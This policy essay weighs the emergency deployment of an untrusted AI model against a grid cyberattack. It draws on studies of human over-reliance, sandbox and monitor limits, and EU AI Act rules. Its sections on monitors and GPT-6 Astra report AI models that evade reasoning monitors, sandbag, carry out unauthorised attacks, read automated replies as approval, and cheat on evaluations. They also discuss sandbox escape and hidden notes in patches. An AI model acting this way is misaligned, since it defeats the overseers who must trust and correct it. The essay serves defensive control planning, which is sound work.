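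The advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it helped most when people had two seconds to look. Participants changed their answers in 17.7% of the two-second cases, compared with 14.8% of the ten-second cases. Part of this increase occurred because their first answers were worse under time pressure, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more mistakes to correct.

On the pairs the system got wrong, people became less accurate after seeing its advice, because many gave up a correct answer. Their accuracy fell by 44% of its original level with a two-second limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. These differences could be due to chance, because the system made only two mistakes at each time limit. The experiment therefore shows that people relied more on the system under time pressure, but not that time pressure made them accept more of its errors.

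Experts show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image.

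The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right about whether the percentage was above or below a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown, so it didn't make them more common. But the experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

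The 7% figure is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the chance of following bad advice must be higher. But the experts never repeated the task without AI, and some might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. With only 19 cases in each group, the study could also have missed a real effect of the countdown on how often experts made an error by following the AI.

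An older experiment, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), is consistent with a small effect. People who made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice became only marginally more over-reliant when short of time, but people who saw the advice first were significantly faster under time pressure. For the grid's operators, having engineers read a patch before they see the vetted model's rating is a good precaution against a shared mistake, but a team with a long queue of patches would have an obvious reason to abandon it.

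### Bad advice without a deadline

People can make serious errors by trusting a machine's suggestions, even when they aren't in a hurry. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists were given a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

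Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops are far larger than any that the time limits produced in the other experiments, so the operators might gain more from changing how engineers see advice than from giving them a few extra minutes.

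Like the ten correct suggestions at the start, an untrusted model's first patches will probably be good, whether or not the model is misaligned. After a night of good patches, the engineers may check the next ones less carefully.

Reviewers may also be less likely to reject a bad patch if rejecting it takes more effort than approving it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Grid engineers may be able to approve a patch with one click but have to write an explanation to reject it. The operators could require a short reason for both, so that the two take similar effort.

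A reviewer who feels unsure before seeing a system's advice may be more likely to accept it when it is wrong. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, when the system was wrong, participants whose first answer was a guess switched to the system's answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain.

People's confidence is a less reliable sign of whether they are right once they have seen the advice. Participants in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a 2026 study of organisational decisions, were right 53% of the time with correct advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice that sounded confident. Their average confidence was 63% in both cases. The grid's operators should therefore ask engineers how sure they are before showing them the rating, and send the uncertain cases to a second reviewer.

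### From the laboratory to the control room

None of these experiments closely resembles a power grid under attack. Looking at a face for two seconds is very different from studying a patch for six minutes, and an engineer can also run the patch, look at the test results or ask a colleague. Participants had no blackout to worry about, which may have made them calmer than grid engineers but also less careful. In most of these studies the machine was wrong quite often, whereas the vetted model's mistakes might be so rare that engineers stop expecting them.

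Researchers also create time pressure differently from how it arises at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases, not because a clock is counting down. Participants in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used an AI assistant to look for defects in court cases. They generally agreed with its correct recommendations and became more accurate, but they had ten minutes for each case, whereas real reviewers take an average of four. The paper also warns that people who used the assistant for weeks or months might come to rely on it too much or too little.

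A more basic difference is that the advice in these experiments was wrong by accident or because the researchers made it wrong, not because a system was trying to deceive the reviewer. A misaligned model might write its patches and explanations to look convincing, which would make an engineer less likely to catch a harmful patch than these experiments suggest.

The experiments are therefore better evidence that advice can mislead reviewers than of how often it would mislead the grid's engineers. But even an effect too small for the experiments to confirm could change the decision. In the first grid example, engineers miss 25% of harmful attempts, the expected damage is $400 million and the remaining benefit is $800 million. Suppose that every harmful attempt is a patch the vetted model has wrongly rated as safe, and that engineers who see the rating abandon their correct judgements at the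 rates Hua and colleagues observed.

At the ten-second rate, the engineers would miss 48% of harmful patches, and the expected damage would be about $770 million. At the two-second rate, they would miss 58%, and the expected damage would be about $930 million. The operators should deploy the model only in the first case. These miss rates are based on a face-matching task, so they aren't reliable forecasts for engineers, but the operators should still leave a much wider margin than $30 million for the effects of haste.

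### COVID-19 prediction models

Hospitals faced a milder version of this choice in 2020. Doctors wanted to know which COVID-19 patients were about to get much worse, and many US hospitals already had software designed to predict this for patients in general. Epic, which supplied their electronic records, had built a deterioration index that recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

The index was attractive because it was available immediately, as an existing AI model would be in the grid attack. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* points out that Epic had not designed its index to predict respiratory deterioration in COVID-19 patients. In April 2020, more than 100 US hospitals had Epic's index, and nobody had published research on whether it worked. Doctors still used it widely during the pandemic.

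Researchers also built hundreds of new models. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants et al., 2020) first appeared in the BMJ that April and was updated for two years. The final version covered 731 new models or validations, of which 606 concerned a person's future risk. The reviewers judged 545 of these 606 (90%) to have a high risk of bias and only 29 to have a low one. Inadequate samples were among the most common problems.

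A high risk of bias means that flaws in a study could make the model look more accurate than it is. Some of the 545 models may have predicted well, but a hospital could not have known that from the published results. Hospitals also did not adopt all of these models, so the review is better evidence about the quality of hurried research than about what happened to patients.

Early on, nobody had enough data on the new disease. The developers of the COVID-19 vulnerability index, for instance, built it from records of patients without COVID-19. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* describes how other researchers later tested it on patients who had the disease. An emergency model for the grid would have a similar problem if the attackers used a method that none of its tests covered.

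The first independent evaluation of Epic's index, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), covered patients admitted between March 9 and May 20, 2020. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares it with later studies. The review's main measure is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who gets worse than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

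In that evaluation of 392 patients at the University of Michigan, the index scored 0.79. In another Michigan study, it scored 0.80 both for 607 COVID-19 patients and for the hospital's other patients. But in a study of 500 COVID-19 patients elsewhere, it scored only 0.63, which is not much better than chance. A hospital that used the index without checking it could not know which result it would get.

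The index could have a respectable score and still miss many patients. At one alarm threshold in the 392-patient study, 74% of the patients it flagged got worse, but it flagged only 39% of those who got worse, missing about 63 of 103. Doctors could reasonably have treated an alarm as a warning, but they would have been badly mistaken to assume that patients without one were safe. Engineers should be equally careful with a patch that the vetted model has not flagged.

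Measured performance also depends on whether a tool is scored on single predictions or whole cases. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined more than five million predictions for 13,737 patients. The index performed acceptably when each prediction was scored separately, but poorly when each patient's whole hospital stay was scored. A monitor for the grid model could similarly do well on individual actions and still miss the one harmful attempt in a week of work.

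Patel and colleagues also looked at Epic's other tools. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the independent studies gave a combined score of 0.65. The researchers recommend that hospitals test these tools on their own patients before using them. The equivalent for a grid operator would be a test on its own control software, because a developer's results may come from much tidier systems.

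The precedent shows that institutions under pressure do adopt tools before checking them, and that the results can vary a great deal from one site to another. It doesn't show whether people can control a misaligned model, because these tools were simple predictors that produced a score. Doctors could ignore the score, and the models could not act on it, hide anything or reach another computer. The studies measured how well the models predicted, so they also don't show how many patients the untested tools helped or harmed.

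Hospitals could also have tested the index without letting it affect care, by recording its scores and comparing them with what happened to the patients. The grid's operators could do something similar for the first day or two. The new model would recommend repairs based on copied logs while engineers worked without seeing its recommendations, and another team would compare those recommendations with what the engineers did. An agent is harder to test this way than a predictor, because an agent's actions change what happens next. But the test would at least show whether the model's advice was good before anyone relied on it.

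### What preparation can recover

Once the operators have built a sandbox, they can rehearse getting a model running in it. If the first rehearsal takes two days and the fifth takes four hours, they have gained most of two days for testing. They should hold some rehearsals at night, with whoever is on duty, because an exercise run by the best engineers on a weekday afternoon will make the set-up look easier than it is.

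Reviewers need practice as well as warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images made up of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong advice about one type of image. In the first phase, warned participants misclassified 32% of those images and unwarned participants misclassified 35%. In a later phase, the rates were 15% and 24%. The warning seems to have helped eventually, but warned participants still did much worse than people who had worked without AI, who misclassified 4% of those images in the first phase and 6% in the later one.

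Experience may help more. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, reliance on the AI was lower by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, which is as much as the countdown raised it. More experienced people may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that training would have the same effect. Even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment misread more than half of the mammograms for which the advice was wrong.

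A sensible exercise would have engineers review real patches in the time they would have during an attack. Mixed in would be some harmful patches that the vetted model had rated as safe, and the engineers would learn afterwards which of these they had missed. Bengio and colleagues report that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so some of the wrong ratings should come early. The exercise would also give the operators a rough estimate of m before they needed it.

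The third thing to prepare is the model. A developer could agree to run the grid's tests on each new version as soon as training ends, so that part of the evidence exists before anyone asks for it. Each version would have to be tested separately, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model it was meant to replace. The operators would also have to keep the tests secret, or developers might train their models to pass them.

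This could be valuable even if it saved only a day. In the earlier example, two days of testing cost $100 million in delay but exposed half of the models that would make a harmful attempt, which raised the expected net gain from $400 million to $472 million. If the operators could get the same results in one day, the delay would cost half as much, and the remaining benefit would be $750 million. The expected net gain would then be 0.96 × 750 − 0.04 × 0.25 × 20,000, or $520 million.

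Governments also have to decide which preparations to pay for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot of one way to do this, run in the summer of 2026. The researchers collected nearly 30 varied scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They then asked what a government would need to be able to do in each, rather than predicting the most likely crisis.

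They avoid predictions because a government can prepare thoroughly for the wrong event. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A grid operator who rehearsed only one kind of attack could make a similar mistake.

For each capability, such as cutting off a deployed AI system, the team asked whether a competent government could improvise it in the time the scenario allowed, how much it would help, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do. They concluded that governments could not improvise most of the capabilities the team rated. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. If this is right, the grid's government would be better prepared for the original attack than for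 a model that escaped while fighting that attack.

But this is very limited evidence. The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. They describe the results as preliminary and the specific ranking as tentative. They also assumed a generally competent government and did not assess what any actual government could do. They did not test whether an emergency team could safely deploy an untrusted model.

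Their most practical recommendations don't depend much on the numbers. Governments should choose a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and check which working relationships they already have with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators.

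## How the safeguards hold up with more capable models

Officials turn to an untrusted model because the vetted one isn't good enough, so in a bad enough emergency they will want the strongest model available. The skill that makes it useful also makes it harder to contain. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a circuit breaker's software may well find one in a sandbox's software. And if it writes better patches than the vetted model can, the vetted model will be worse at judging them.

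In the decision rule, a stronger model brings a larger benefit, but the safeguards miss more of its harmful attempts, and each successful attempt does more damage. The benefit can't exceed what the attack would have destroyed, but the damage could keep growing. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, compare three untrusted models, each with an 8% chance of making a harmful attempt.

| Model | Remaining benefit | Chance of missing an attempt | Damage if it succeeds | Expected damage | Net gain |
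|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little stronger than the vetted model | 300 | 10% | 10,000 | 80 | 220 |
| Much stronger | 800 | 25% | 20,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Strongest available | 1,000 | 50% | 40,000 | 1,600 | −600 |

The operators should choose the middle model. The strongest one would be worth using only if its chance of making a harmful attempt were below 5%, and no rushed test could reliably tell 5% from 8%. Officials should therefore start with the weakest model that can do the job and ask what a stronger one would add. Sometimes no intermediate model is available, as with OpenAI's models in Zero Energy.

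### Software boundaries

Tests on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack, show that models are quickly getting better at breaking through software defences. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs a power grid.

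AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which had the same name. If a developer offers the grid's operators an "updated" version of a model they have already tested, the operators should treat it as a new model.

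Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. The networks were small and had no defenders, the models started with access to them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished.

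Those results, which AISI published in December 2026, also have caveats. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

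There is also evidence that some software still withstands attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did much better than an earlier model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. However, OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

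The head start inside the network makes these results weaker evidence about outside attackers. This limitation matters less for an emergency deployment, because the operators put the model inside their own systems. But a small sandbox has fewer places to look for a flaw than a company network, so the operators should keep the sandbox as simple as they can.

They also shouldn't rely too heavily on testing the sandbox by having the vetted model try to escape first. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model from a year earlier could complete tasks only about one-sixth as long. AISI's estimate covers narrow hacking exercises rather than sandbox escapes, but a sandbox that contained the older model could still fail to contain the new one.

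The median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours, so frequent resets might help. If the operators wiped the sandbox every four hours and restarted the model from clean copies, a slow escape attempt would have to start over each time. But the model could leave notes to itself in the finished patches, which engineers would carry over. A reset also wouldn't stop a model that found a way out in ten minutes. The operators should make sure no cable connects the sandbox to live circuit breakers, since a model's skill with software doesn't help it cross a physical gap.

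### Monitors that are weaker than the model

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning might be fragile and that developers' design choices could damage it.

A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a decline with GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got certain kinds of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no sign that the model hid its reasoning inside ordinary text, so the company thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

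These tests show what Astra can do when someone asks it to evade monitoring, not what it does unprompted. OpenAI's findings have some support from AISI's independent review, which The Stack reports also found Astra's reasoning more opaque than its predecessors'. The limit to simple tasks wouldn't reassure the grid's engineers much, because leaving one safety check out of a patch takes very little reasoning.

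OpenAI could warn people about Astra because it had measured the change before releasing the model. Operators of a model that finished training last week may have no such measurement. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. AISI's summary of their work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that current methods largely work well on today's systems, but that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties it depends on. Until someone has tested the new model's written reasoning, the operators should treat it as a possible source of warnings and never as evidence that an action is safe.

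Operators can still monitor the model's actions, but AISI found that experts disagree about whether this, together with measures such as blocking or reversing suspicious actions, will be enough to prevent harm. For the grid, much depends on how obvious the harm is. A vetted model, or even a simple program, can recognise an attempt to contact an outside computer however clever the untrusted model is. But a vetted model may not recognise a subtle weakness in a patch that it couldn't have written. A monitor that catches nine out of ten forbidden connections might catch only one in ten harmful patches, so the operators need to estimate its miss rate for each kind of action.

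### Conflicting evidence about GPT-6 Astra

Weaker monitoring would matter less if more capable models were also less likely to attempt harm. OpenAI says this was true of Astra, which it found better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

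By contrast, in AISI's security simulations, which ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of its runs and Sol in 6.3%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra's actions included using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Both findings could be correct, since everyday coding and security exercises may bring out different behaviour. The grid job partly resembles both, but repairing software during a cyberattack is security work, so AISI's result deserves more weight there. That result also doesn't depend on OpenAI's assessment of its own product. And when a model has become harder to monitor, a low number of flags could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was harder to see.

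AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. After noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real, the model may have treated the attack as harmless, or it may have behaved better than it would elsewhere. Based on its records and earlier incidents, AISI considered it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The same problem affects reassuring results. Apollo Research also tested Astra and concluded, as quoted in Transformer, that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised tests. OpenAI has since added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

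In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The grid's operators should make sure that only a named person can grant a request and that silence counts as a refusal.

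### Work that auditors cannot follow

A human auditor can find a stolen password in a log without being as capable as the model, but judging whether the model had a good reason for an unfamiliar repair is much harder. In Zero Energy, AISI saw the models devise new techniques and build their own tools in ways it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. An engineer reading a record of similar work on the grid might see thousands of reasonable steps and not understand their combined effect.

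The volume of text is also a problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Much of this may be the same text processed repeatedly, but even 1% of it would be roughly 550,000 words, which would take someone about 37 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An emergency team would have to give most of the reading to another AI, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did.

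Scalable oversight is the problem of judging AI work when people lack the expertise, money or time to evaluate it properly. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists it among the areas where the field still needs good tests. Engineers in the grid's control room would be short of time even if they had the expertise.

A model might also interfere with the evidence that auditors use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, discusses a stage at which AI could replace all of a developer's research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress. By then, AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be good at deception. Anthropic recommends that analyses of AI risk at that stage meet "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully address the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

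This is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unilaterally, but promises to require a strong argument along these lines if it has such a model and a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic doesn't say what would count as a very high standard. The threshold is far above what the operators need to repair circuit breakers, but the grid model could tamper with evidence well before it could replace a research department.

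A lower threshold in the same policy is closer to the grid case. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and deceiving people, enough that sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to concern AI companies first but says it may later apply to systems used in government. At first, a developer might argue mainly that its model isn't capable of such sabotage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the developer to have to point to some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive.

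More capable models are harder to justify deploying in an emergency. With a weak model, officials can argue that it couldn't do much harm even if it tried, and they can test that fairly quickly. They can't argue this about the strongest model, so they need evidence about its inclinations. That evidence takes the longest to gather, and the grid's operators can't get it in a few days. But they can check whether the model could have written or changed each piece of evidence they do have. Records made by equipment outside the sandbox would pass this check. The model's own test reports would fail, and so would a summary by a vetted model that had read little besides those reports.

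### What people can check for themselves

Some work stays easy to check however capable the model is. If the model reports a flaw in the grid's software, engineers can check whether the flaw exists. If it writes a patch, they can test the patch on the replica to see whether the flaw is gone and the breakers still open and close.

A formally verified proof is even better. It proves mathematically that a piece of software always meets a stated requirement, and a simple program can check every step. The checker doesn't have to understand how the model found the proof, so a brilliant model has no advantage over it. But people still have to choose the right requirement. For example, a proof that a breaker opens only on command doesn't show that only authorized people can send the command. Stating requirements for old control software could also take far longer than the attack allows.

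Tests on the replica are less conclusive because they cover only the conditions that engineers thought to try. A model can also learn to pass the tests without fixing the problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The operators should therefore hide some tests from the model, run them on equipment it can't alter, and reject any patch more complicated than the repair seems to need.

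Even if engineers check a model's work perfectly, they won't learn what it left out. Suppose the new model finds 100 flaws and reports 95. Engineers confirm all 95, but five ways into the grid remain open. This worry isn't just theoretical, because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. The engineers could ask a model from another developer to search the same software, though it might not be good enough to find the missing five.

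The UK Government has tried this kind of work in its own departments, where teams used leading models to look for flaws in government code. One team put each codebase through several steps designed to challenge its own findings. This is encouraging for the grid, but the departments' code was already public, so they could share it with AI companies after little additional review. The grid's software is secret, and a list of its flaws would be dangerous if an attacker obtained it.

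Engineers have no equivalent of the replica for testing other outputs. If the model recommends giving up one region to save another, they will never see what would have happened otherwise. If it names the country behind the attack, proof may come years later or never. Engineers can partly check forecasts of where the attackers will go next by asking for 20 predictions about the next few hours and counting how many come true. However, acting on a prediction would change the result, and a model could gain their trust by being right about 19 small things, then mislead them about a large one.

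### Advice that leaves the sandbox

A sandbox can work perfectly and still not prevent harm, because the model is there to give people answers they will use. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency warns of the security risks of agents, which it contrasts with older AI systems that mainly produce information for people to review (ASD, 2026). The warning is right for a model with access to live equipment, but a model that only produces information could also do enormous damage if the people reviewing it cannot tell whether it is true.

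Suppose the grid model has only copied logs and no connection to anything, and it produces a detailed, convincing analysis of the attackers' methods that attributes the attack to a foreign government. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who blamed China for an attack regarded it as an act of war. Officials who did the same because of the model's analysis could start a conflict far more damaging than the blackout, even if every safeguard around the sandbox worked as intended.

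Analysing copied logs was the safest of the four levels of access to the grid, with a remaining benefit of $150 million and a 2% chance of an undetected harmful attempt. The operators should therefore accept the risk if the possible damage is no more than $7.5 billion. A wrong decision about which control centre to inspect would do much less damage than that, but a war would do far more. The risk from the model's advice therefore depends mainly on the decision it informs, and restricting the model's access does little to reduce that risk.

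Operators can often turn an unverifiable claim into something people can check. If the model's answer places the attackers in a particular control centre, an engineer can go and look. If it attributes the attack to a government, intelligence analysts can ask which records support this, obtain the originals from outside the sandbox, and see whether the records lead them to the same conclusion without reading the model's argument. People then use the model's answer to decide where to look, and act on what they find. Where nobody can find independent evidence, officials should decide as though they had never seen the model's answer. That will be difficult, so it would be better not to ask an untrusted model such questions at all.

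### Whether the monitors can keep up

Supporters of emergency deployment can reply that safeguards improve as well. Each year's strongest model becomes the next year's vetted model, and it will be a much better monitor than the one it replaces. Developers are also putting more resources into monitoring. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to cover all cases where outside customers use Astra with tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

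Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. These safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether a monitor can catch a model that misbehaves on its own.

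Better monitors are now available sooner, too. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The grid's operators could run one of these open-weight models on their own computers as a monitor, but they would have to vet it first, and by then it would be further behind the best closed models.

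But the gap between the untrusted model and the monitor remains even if both improve. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months and the monitor is always six months behind, the untrusted model will always be able to handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the monitor can. Whether that matters depends on the task. A monitor that is six months behind may be good enough to judge a ten-line patch, but on a task as hard as Zero Energy, a difference of one generation decided the outcome.

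The argument that narrow tasks stay checkable is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the monitor catching up with the model. A test on the replica shows whether a breaker closes, regardless of how capable the model is. But a narrow task may not need the strongest model. Officials will be most tempted to use that model for broad questions that nobody else can answer, such as how to end the attack, and the checks are weakest for those questions.

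### Where the case for deployment weakens

The operators can judge each job separately, by how well people can check the result and how far the model's abilities exceed those of its checkers. The judgements below assume a sound sandbox for every job except the last.

| Job | Model a little stronger than its checkers | Model far stronger than its checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in copied software | Strong case | Good case, if operators assume it may withhold some flaws |
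| Writing patches for tests on a replica | Good case | Reasonable case for small, simple patches only |
| Suggesting where the attackers are | Good case, if engineers check each place | Reasonable case, with the same checks |
| Choosing which regions to save | Weak case | Very weak case |
| Naming who is responsible | Very weak case | Almost no case |
| Controlling live equipment | Very weak case | Almost no case |

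A large patch from a far stronger model is probably the hardest case. It could contain the repair that saves the grid, and it would pass every test the engineers could think of, but neither they nor the vetted model would fully understand it. The engineers could ask the untrusted model to split the patch into smaller pieces and explain each one, then have the vetted model write its own version from the explanation. If that version also works, they can install it instead. This takes longer, but the vetted model's version is less likely to contain something the untrusted model hid.

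If the vetted model can't write a working version, the engineers know they can't check the patch. They could still install it at one isolated site, where a hidden flaw could black out a small area but not the whole grid, and watch how it behaves during the attack before using it elsewhere. A flaw designed to stay dormant would go undetected in this trial, so they should be prepared to run the site by hand and replace the patch as soon as someone can write one they understand.

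## Rules that let officials skip a safety check in an emergency

Even with a sound sandbox and patches they can check, the grid's operators might still need permission to use a model before its tests are finished. Lawmakers have written rules that let officials give such permission for medicines, weapons and, more recently, AI systems. The same questions are useful for each: who decides, on what evidence, for how long, under what conditions, and what happens if officials refuse or withdraw permission.

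### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a conformity assessment, which checks that a "high-risk" AI system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses the system. Article 46, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* (2024), lets a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces product rules, authorise a specific high-risk system in its own country before the assessment is finished. It may do so only for exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of life, health and key infrastructure. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

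An attack on a power grid fits those reasons well, but the evidence requirement is harder to meet. Under the article's third paragraph, the authority may issue the authorisation only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight. The authority can therefore excuse a developer from finishing the procedure, but the system must still meet the requirements. This makes sense for a system that has nearly finished its assessment. Testers have barely begun to examine the grid model, so an honest authority might have to refuse to authorise it.

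Under the second paragraph, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation if public security urgently requires it, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results and outputs. A private grid company can't use this provision itself, so it would have to persuade a civil protection authority to put the model into service.

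Discarding the outputs after a refusal is a good rule for analysis, since officials should not keep relying on the model's answer if, for example, it has named a suspect. The rule works less well for patches. Suppose engineers have installed the model's patches at 300 sites by the time the authority refuses. Removing them would bring back the flaws that the attackers are using, and keeping them would leave untrusted code in the grid. It would be safer to stop the model at once and leave each patch in place until engineers can replace it, starting with the most dangerous sites. At 20 sites a day, this would take 15 days, which Article 46 does not allow for.

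The regulator must also report its authorisations to the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If the Commission finds an authorisation unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it. This is a useful check on a regulator that is too close to its own government. But the grid model's tests would take only three weeks, so the objection period could cover most of the emergency. The article sets no maximum length for the exception, although it requires the developer to complete the assessment without undue delay.

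The Act's separate rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions in some ways suit an untrusted model better. Under Article 60, a test may last at most six months, with one possible six-month extension, and people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. However, approval can take 30 days, so the operators would have to apply before the attack.

### Cases the Act may not cover

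The Act does not apply to systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could say that a model defending the grid against a foreign attacker serves only national security, in which case Article 46 would neither permit nor restrict its deployment. But according to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, a system built for national security falls under the Act if someone uses it even temporarily for civilian or public security purposes. Keeping hospitals supplied with electricity seems to be such a purpose.

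The grid model might also fall outside the high-risk category. AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity are high-risk, but the recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A model that only looks for flaws in copied software might therefore need no conformity assessment, so there would be nothing to waive under Article 46. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that controls live circuit breakers would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that writes patches would, even though a bad patch could cause the same blackout.

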